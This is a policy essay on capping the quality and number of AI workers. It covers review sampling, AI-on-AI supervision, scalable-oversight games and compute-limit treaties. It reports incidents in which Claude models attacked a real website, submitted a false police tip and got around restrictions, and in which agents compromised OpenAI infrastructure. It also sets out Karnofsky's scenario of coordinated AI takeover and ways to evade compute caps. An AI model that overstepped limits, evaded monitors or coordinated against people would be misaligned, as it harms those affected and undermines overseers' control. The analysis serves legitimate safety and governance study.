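Random review is therefore good at finding habits, such as inventing references or skipping a safety check, but it is a poor defence against an act that does serious harm the first time, such as an order to shut down a power grid. A reviewer checking 1% of the work would still catch a habit only after an average of 125 occurrences. That may be acceptable for badly formatted invoices but not for wrong doses of medicine.

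The formula overstates the chance of detection if reviewers consistently miss the same kinds of fault. Suppose *d* is 80% because reviewers always recognise four-fifths of the kinds of fault and never recognise the rest. Their chance of catching a habit that appears 500 times is then just under 80%, rather than 98%, and checking more work can hardly improve it.

Reviewers can catch many more faults if they know where to look. If they could identify a high-risk 1% of actions that contained half of the serious faults, they would have a 40% chance of catching a single one. Payments and changes to safety systems, for example, deserve more attention than meeting notes.

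Copies of one model also make errors differently from a human workforce. They share the same weights, so a fault in one copy is probably in all of them. This can make the fault easier to find. A bad habit that one worker shows once a year could go unnoticed for a whole career. If 10,000 copies have the habit, it appears about 190 times a week, and reviewers checking 1% of the work have a 79% chance of catching it within a week. Repairing the model then removes the fault from every copy.

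But shared weights also make rare faults more dangerous. Suppose every copy responds badly to a sudden fall in share prices. Reviewers might find nothing wrong for years, and then millions of copies could make the same mistake at once when prices fall. Human workers would probably react in more varied ways, so some of them could notice the mistake and stop the others.

### Unintended actions in 2026

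AI companies already have far more work to review than people could read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had reached the open internet during security tests (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to read them all.

The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs, as might be expected if copies share their faults. Anthropic found that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of its actions.

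A single act can go unnoticed, as another incident shows. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip from an imaginary witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade creating accounts or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

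Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic also reported other unintended actions, some on government websites. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude gets around a restriction when it should stop. It believes the police tip was example content, not an attempt to mislead anyone. The company says the incidents had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent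 verification.

A quality cap would not have prevented the false tip, because any adult could have written it. The tip was a few readable sentences, and anyone who read them and knew their source would have seen the problem, but Anthropic took more than two months to find them.

Supervisors also need to be able to stop AI workers. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its controls. A company can manage such a pause fairly easily while people still do most jobs, but it would be much harder for a country that relied on AI workers to run its hospitals and power stations.

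### Whether human-level AI could win by numbers

Supervision might fail more dramatically if large numbers of AI systems acted together against people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that they could win without being smarter than people. He starts from the premise that training an AI could cost far more than running it.

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a combined 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times as many workers as Intel or Google employed, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

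Those copies could earn money to buy more computing power and could find ways to use it more efficiently, so their numbers might grow into the billions. Karnofsky argues that billions of AIs with human skills could overpower humanity if they coordinated. The AIs would not need bodies at first, because they could control machines remotely and pay or persuade people to act for them.

Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch off the servers would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way to secure servers of its own. He also argues that a balance of power among many companies and governments with AI would offer no protection if the AIs on every side cooperated with one another. Keeping the number of AIs small might not be enough either, because one AI that escaped control could multiply if plenty of computing power was available to rent.

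The figures look less extreme than they did in 2022. The estimate of up to 170 million agents on top models is fairly close to Karnofsky's several hundred million. But the chips that would run them belong to many owners in rival countries, and each agent is still worse than a skilled professional at much ordinary work.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a larger workforce would bring power so easily. A company that suddenly gained 100 million workers would have to find useful work for them all and keep them from duplicating or obstructing one another's efforts. New medicines and machines would still need trials, factories and customers. Governments that saw one company or country gaining such a workforce might attack it or seize its chips long before it could overpower everyone. The copies might also coordinate unreliably, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns.

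These objections weaken the claim that several hundred million AIs could quickly defeat everyone, but they don't rule out a takeover. A much smaller number could be dangerous if they already ran a country's weapons and communications. Whether the AIs would coordinate against people at all matters more. Karnofsky assumes they would for the sake of argument and leaves that question to other essays. Anthropic's security-test incidents are slightly reassuring because each involved a single copy of Claude, but there were too few to predict how millions of copies would behave.

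If such a revolt were possible, random review would be a poor way to predict it. Karnofsky compares such a revolt to a civil war, in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of success. Years of good work would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the revolt would need to happen only once.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control even if every AI worker did its job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence them directly through voting and consumer choice, and indirectly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers.

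In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. If AI workers replaced people, most of that income would go to whoever owned the AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content.

Humans could lose influence over society without anyone planning it or seizing power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make more decisions. Companies that profit from automation may then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this loss of influence, and they say that nobody has a concrete,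 plausible plan to do so.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy but control less and less of the economy. If total output doubled every year for five years while income from human labour grew by 2% a year, workers would earn about 10% more in total, but their share of output would fall from 60% to 2%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

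A quality cap has little effect on this argument, because an employer may replace a person with an AI worker that is no better but much cheaper. The cap could keep people in jobs that require exceptional ability, but most workers don't have such jobs.

The argument is weaker about what would happen next. People would still own companies and land, and elected governments could tax AI profits and share them out. Democratic institutions might also survive, as Norway's did after it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A quality cap would interrupt some of that progress, which could give governments time to respond. But AI could keep replacing workers as its costs fell, even after it stopped getting better.

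Reviewing AI work would not reveal this problem, because every piece of work might be correct. A government would have to track other things, such as how much household income depends on human labour and how often officials reject an AI's recommendation. If officials approve everything because they have no time to investigate, they have formal authority but no real control.

### AI supervisors of equal ability

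The best reply to these worries about numbers is that AI workers can supervise one another. Human attention is scarce, but under a quality cap AI attention is as plentiful as AI labour. Suppose Bloc A assigns one in six of its AI workers to checking the others, and each can check work five times as fast as another produces it. The 13.3 million checkers could then review everything the other 66.7 million did. If they noticed 80% of the faults in the work they reviewed, they would have an 80% chance of catching a single harmful act, compared with 0.8% if they reviewed only a 1% sample.

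People would need to investigate only the alarms. If each AI worker completed a one-hour task every hour and the checkers raised a false alarm on one task in 1,000, there would be 1.6 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, about 33,000 people on duty could investigate them all. If one task in 100 caused a false alarm, it would take about 330,000 people, still far fewer than the 8.9 million human managers.

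Anthropic already uses a similar system. It has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This lets people intervene in the few cases that matter without reading millions of ordinary transcripts.

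A cap should also help by keeping the supervisor and the worker at a similar level. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how oversight depends on the gap between them. They had language models play games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to stop it, then rated each model's skill with Elo scores, which chess players also use. The supervisor's chance of winning is:

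1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

Here *g* is the other model's score in the game minus the supervisor's. The supervisor wins half the time when the scores are equal, 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind, and 91% of the time when it is 400 points ahead.

General ability affects each game differently. In the debate game, better judges were more successful, but better debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hidden faults in computer programs, attackers gained more from greater ability than supervisors did. When Engels and colleagues applied their theory to a general ability gap of 400 points, they found these chances that oversight would succeed:

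| Game | What the supervisor does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identifies a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevents an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further when the supervised systems were stronger, which is a good argument for capping quality. Without a cap, developers might have to use trusted models to supervise stronger ones, then use those to supervise even stronger ones. Every step has to succeed, so each added step lowers the overall chance of success, just as each added layer of managers does. Under a cap, no AI would be too advanced for an equally able supervisor to check, so developers would not need such a chain.

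But equal ability doesn't guarantee good supervision. A 50% chance of catching a dangerous act is far too low, so the task has to favour the supervisor. Workplaces can arrange this by requiring explanations, limiting what each AI worker may access, and having a person approve important actions. In an example from The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data-processing system, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use.

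The experiments are also fairly weak evidence about real work. The planted faults only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to people. A model that describes an escape in a role-playing game may be unable to carry one out. The results are more useful for showing that the ability gap matters than for predicting how often supervision would fail.

Work that people can read line by line, such as a mathematical argument, is much easier to check than an unexplained answer, but someone still has to check it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and other work that relied on it, and it revised 14 others. One small error can affect everything built on it, and no person could understand a society that ran on billions of documents a day, even if every document were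 readable.

Competition could also lead companies to supervise less than they can. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company may have enough people and monitoring tools but leave them unused to save money or time. Bloc A might be tempted to move its checkers to other work, which would increase its useful AI workforce by 20%. But if that workforce doubled every year, it would grow by the same amount in about three months anyway. Careful supervision would therefore delay Bloc A much less than governments in a race might fear.

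The remaining weakness is that AI checkers may share the workers' faults. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 20%, in which case the second check is useless. Models from different developers should make more varied mistakes, though they often learn from much of the same text.

Before relying on AI supervisors, an operator can test whether they make the same mistakes by planting known, harmless faults in finished work and giving the work to checkers from several developers. If two checkers each miss 20% of the faults and about 4% get past both, their errors are close to independent. If nearly 20% get past both, adding similar checkers won't help, and people need to review that kind of work themselves or allow less of it.

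## Limiting the amount of AI as well as its quality

Supervision would be much easier if the AI workforce stopped doubling. That would require a *scale cap*, a limit on how much AI people run. The cap could apply to the number of systems, the chips, the power or the work done.

### Seven quantities a government could limit

In the earlier calculations, the number of AI workers, *N*, is *C*/*c*, where *C* is inference compute and *c* is the compute each worker needs. Growth depends on the labour supply, *L*, which includes these workers, and on *s*, the share of output that people reinvest. Each possible limit affects a different term.

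| Limit on | Effect on the growth calculation | Who could measure it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Holds back quality and slows the fall in *c*, but leaves *C* alone | AI companies, and inspectors with access to chip records | Split one training run into several, or train on a stronger model's answers |
| Inference compute | Limits *C* | Data centre operators | Report the work as training or ordinary computing |
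| Chip production | Limits growth in *C* | Inspectors in chip factories | Stockpile chips beforehand, or use consumer chips |
| Data-centre power | Limits *C*, until chips do more with each watt | Grid companies and satellite analysts | Install private generators |
| Licensed AI workers | Limits *N*, and therefore *L* | A licensing office that audits operators | Run each licensed worker faster |
| Robots | Limits physical labour, which is part of *L* | Robot makers and factory inspectors | Classify robots as ordinary machines |
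| Share of output reinvested | Limits *s* | Statisticians and tax offices | Record factory equipment as consumer goods |

Chip production is probably the easiest thing to monitor. Aguirre says that only ASML makes the machines that etch AI chips, and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. But chips already sold would keep running. Inspectors would also have to track total computing power as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of one kind of AI chip rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

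An American town's vote against a data centre is a much weaker limit, because the builder can look for another town.

### How a fixed compute limit wears out

Suppose a treaty freezes inference compute at the amount that runs 10 million AI workers today. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, roughly the rate estimated earlier, the same compute runs 30 million workers after one year, 90 million after two and 270 million after three. Inspectors checking the chips would miss this growth because the hardware would be unchanged. A limit on electricity would weaken even faster, because newer chips also do more computation per watt.

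To keep the number at 10 million, the regulator would have to divide the compute limit by three every year, leaving less than 4% of the original limit after three years. The regulator couldn't keep doing this for very long. Aguirre would limit each AI system to 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do. Divided by three every year, that limit would fall to the capacity of a single H100 after about ten and a half years. Aguirre expects compute limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and to become less relevant as algorithms improve.

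**Tightening the limit** keeps the rule simple, but chip owners would have to switch off two-thirds of their remaining capacity each year. The regulator would also have to estimate efficiency correctly. If it assumed a threefold yearly gain and the real one was fivefold, the AI workforce would still grow 4.6-fold in three years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why such estimates are difficult. The known relationships between training compute and ability assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving rapidly. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.)

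**Counting work done** avoids this problem, because an hour of work counts the same however little computing it takes. It also comes closest to measuring what a scale cap is meant to control. But inspectors would need a standard for how much work counts as an hour, and they would have to look at what customers use AI for. Counting tokens would be less intrusive, but operators could get more work out of each token.

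**Restricting efficiency research** would slow the erosion by targeting its cause. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI development, wanted legal limits on publishing new learning algorithms, like those on military radar research. In reply, a co-author worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient algorithm that nobody else knew about. Each government could then run powerful AI in secret.

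*AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite: making companies publish their research. Companies would then have less reason to race for better algorithms, since their rivals would get them too. The first commenter objected that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away, as Google did with the design behind modern language models. Openness could plausibly both weaken the motive for efficiency research and spread each discovery to every operator at once.

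Another way to slow efficiency research is to limit the computing power it uses. In an interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). This could increase the number of AI workers at first. OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models in 2025, so raising that to 80% would let it run about 1.8 times as many AI workers.

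It is probably best to count the work AI does at large operators and back this up with a compute limit that tightens every year. Tradable compute permits need particular care. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose them in *AI Cap-and-Trade* partly to reward efficiency, which would help smaller companies and the environment but make a compute limit lose its effect sooner.

### The ceiling that keeps growth at 5%

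If half of their hours are useful, Bloc A's 80 million AI workers do the work of 168 million full-time workers. Suppose the bloc also has 500 million human workers, for a total workforce equivalent to 668 million people. If buildings and machines expand in step with the workforce, then:

output growth ≈ workforce growth + technology growth / (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.35, technology improving by 1% a year adds about 1.5 percentage points to output growth. For output growth to stay at 5%, the workforce can therefore grow by 3.5%, or about 23 million full-time workers. If the human workforce stays the same size, the bloc can add 11 million AI workers. But its existing compute could run 240 million AI workers after efficiency triples over a year, so the bloc would have to cut its inference compute by 62%.

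| Highest permitted growth | AI workers allowed after one year | Cut in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 85 million | 65% |
| 5% | 91 million | 62% |
| 10% | 107 million | 55% |
| 30% | 171 million | 29% |

Even a bloc willing to accept 30% growth would have to reduce its compute in the first year. Once AI did nearly all the work, the bloc would have to cut compute by 57% a year to keep growth at 30%. The ceilings could be somewhat higher at first, because new workers produce less until they have enough buildings and machines.

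A quality cap makes these ceilings less restrictive. If AI research raised technology growth to 3% a year, technology alone would contribute 4.6 percentage points of economic growth, so a 5% limit on that growth would leave room for only about a million more AI workers.

Applying the same growth limit to both blocs would change the balance between them. If Bloc B also had 500 million human workers, it could add nine million AI workers to its 20 million in a year, and Bloc A's lead would shrink from 4:1 to about 3:1. Bloc A would probably demand equal percentage increases in AI workers instead, which would preserve its lead but let its total workforce grow faster than Bloc B's.

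A limit on reinvestment could achieve the same growth rate without counting AI workers. In the worked example with $30,000 AI workers and constant technology, growth stays at 5% if people reinvest no more than 15% of output, compared with the fifth or so that Americans already invest. If the cost of an AI worker fell to $10,000, the limit would have to drop to 7%, so a fixed limit would also stop working as AI gets cheaper.

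### The limits that researchers have proposed

Aguirre's proposal limits the total computing behind any AI output, including training, to 10^27 operations, and also limits the speed of each system. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations a second. The speed limit is high if the aim is to restrict the number of AIs. It allows one system almost as much computing as OpenAI used to run all its models in October 2025, enough for about six million AI workers at Epoch AI's median estimate. Aguirre counts connected networks as one system, so the rule would limit the size of a team of AIs, but an owner could run many separate teams.

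Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would channel all frontier AI development through one international body and ban some kinds. He thinks it would take even more political will. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have set a computing threshold for a worldwide moratorium, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

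MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is closer to a cap on AI's quality than a cap on its amount. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training, restrict dangerous research and track chips. It would cap training at 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. People could keep using existing AI, so the number of AI workers could still increase. But the research restrictions should slow efficiency gains, and the chip tracking would give the coalition most of what it would need to limit running AI as well.

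*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario that combines both kinds of cap. The United States and China agree to raise AI's abilities slowly, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The scenario also limits how fast the production of robots and computing power may grow. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the limit is fourfold a year, and in 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

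These limits still allow very fast growth. The world's AI computing power has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, so a fourfold limit would not restrain today's chip makers. If each H100 could run as many AI workers as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, five billion H100s would support about 73 billion AI workers, though expert-level AI might need more computing power. In the scenario, American output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, and Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the middle of the decade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year.

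The reviewer instead expects growth of 30 to 60% a year, under weaker restrictions. Either figure meets the definition of explosive growth. *AI 2040* is a plan to prevent superintelligence from arriving too early, and it accepts rapid economic change along the way. Keeping economic change slow would require far lower limits.

### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Enforcing most of these limits starts with a register of chips. Inspectors could trace chips already in use through sales records and register new ones by watching factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that *AI 2040* expects this to find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would move those chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect.

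The chips could do some of the checking. Aguirre describes chips that sign messages with a secret code, which would let inspectors estimate where the chips are. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Other features could restrict which chips connect to one another, or stop a chip after a set number of operations until it receives a new licence.

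Power monitoring is a useful cross-check. If a company claims to have switched off two-thirds of its chips, its electricity use should drop by roughly as much. But electricity readings can't show whether the remaining chips are training a model or running AI workers, so inspectors would still need access to the data centres.

Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that checking would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with the chips, but Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one or two years to develop. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support developing them.

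Hidden chips become more important as a limit tightens. If Bloc A hid 1.5% of its chips, it could secretly run 1.2 million AI workers. If efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could run 32 million after three years, while the treaty might still hold Bloc A's declared workforce near 80 million. *AI 2040* calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce runaway AI progress, but that depends partly on slowing research into better algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagreed about secret projects and remains quite uncertain.

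Consumer chips are another way around the register. Nobody could easily gather enough of them today without attracting attention, but an economic boom might change that. Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would limit consumer hardware production with tradable permits, or require chip designs that can't train AI, if production looked likely to reach about twice its current level.

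### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

A recent delay at Anthropic shows how little a narrow limit may achieve. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic's existing models stayed available, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend.

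Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had already paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. No incident prompted the latest delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

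The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working and could use the models they already had.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

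In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay would be this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

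None of these measures limits how many AI workers people run. At the eightfold yearly growth estimated earlier, that number would rise by 27% during a six-week pause. The pause is therefore a poor test of capping the amount of AI, but it suggests that a limit on one stage of development has little effect while research and chip production continue.

### The case against a scale cap

The biggest drawback is the wealth and knowledge that people would give up. An economy growing at 31% a year would be 15 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.6 times at 5%. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer to find and calls this "a real cost", but replies that people could still get most of the benefits later if they waited until AI was safe. Later benefits would do little for people who are ill now. Astral Codex Ten adds that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers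 that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

A country that ignored the limit would also gain on the others. If one bloc kept to 5% growth while an equally large rival grew at 31%, the rival's economy would be three times the size of the bloc's after five years. MIRI argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or detect them. This argument is good for small countries but much weaker if China or the United States refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of anything like their plan happening at only 5 to 20%.

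Whoever issued the permits would have enormous power. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion. A government could give them to its supporters or deny them to opponents. Because computing would also need a licence, it could switch off a rival company's AI workers. Aguirre accepts that national government control of computing would look a lot like nationalisation, and suggests that licences could require signatures from several independent authorities. *AI 2040* would pay out some of the permit money to every citizen.

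Governments would also have to agree on how high to set the limits. The review of *AI 2040* predicts a hard negotiation over robots, because a per-person limit would erode China's lead over the United States, while a limit based on existing robots would preserve it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has detailed rules for making computing visible to governments but no procedure for deciding what governments should allow.

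### What happens if the limit ends

A scale cap that only postponed change could make it more sudden. Suppose a treaty limits the world to 10 million AI workers for three years and then collapses. The next table shows how many could run once idle chips were back in use, if raw computing power otherwise grew 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency threefold.

| During the three years | AI workers when the limit ends |
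|---|---|
| Chips and software both improve freely | 4.7 billion |
| Chip stock frozen, software improves | 270 million |
| Chip stock grows, software frozen | 176 million |
| Both frozen | 10 million |

The first case is somewhat extreme, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them. But a government or company that expected the treaty to fail might stockpile chips. The safest scale cap would therefore limit both chip production and use, and governments would raise it in steps if they decided to end it.

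Kokotajlo expects that if an agreement like *AI 2040* broke down, developers might resume the race with 10 to 100 times the computing power they had when they stopped. He wants the United States and China to be able to destroy data centres built during the agreement, so that neither could gain by ending it. That ability might deter cheating, but it could also give each side a reason to attack first in a crisis. The reviewer was unsure how to analyse the threat and questioned how reliably similar provisions for destroying robots would work.

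Davidson compares the accumulated computing power to dry tinder, because a treaty that let chips pile up could make runaway AI progress possible where a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented it. The reviewer replies that researchers would probably understand AI safety better by then, and that people would still have some control over the speed. That makes a long agreement more worthwhile, provided researchers use the time well, but governments would find a sudden jump from millions of AI workers to billions just as hard to handle.

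### Using both caps together

| | Quality cap alone | Scale cap alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Potentially explosive | Slow only while each worker's output stays limited | Slow if the limit on numbers is low and keeps up with efficiency |
| Research | Slower, especially where talent matters most | A few exceptional systems could still make rapid discoveries | Slowest |
| Military balance | Favours the side with more compute and factories | A secret gain in quality could overturn it | Changes most slowly, if inspections work |
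| Supervision | Work is easier to understand, but there is more and more of it | Less work, but people may not understand it | Less work, and easier to understand |
| If the limits end | Better models could arrive quickly | Numbers could surge | Both could happen at once |

Capping only the number of AI workers would make their quality more valuable. If Bloc A may run only 80 million AI workers, making each twice as productive is as good as getting permits for 80 million more. Companies would therefore put their money into better models, which are harder to supervise and easier to develop unseen. Adding a quality cap prevents much of this, and the limit on numbers prevents the growth that a quality cap alone would allow.

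Enforcing the two caps would also require much of the same inspection. Inspectors checking that nobody is training a forbidden model would already be inside the data centres where AI workers run. If governments could agree on only one cap, a scale cap would do more to slow the economy and the growth of arsenals, while a quality cap would do more to keep AI's work understandable.
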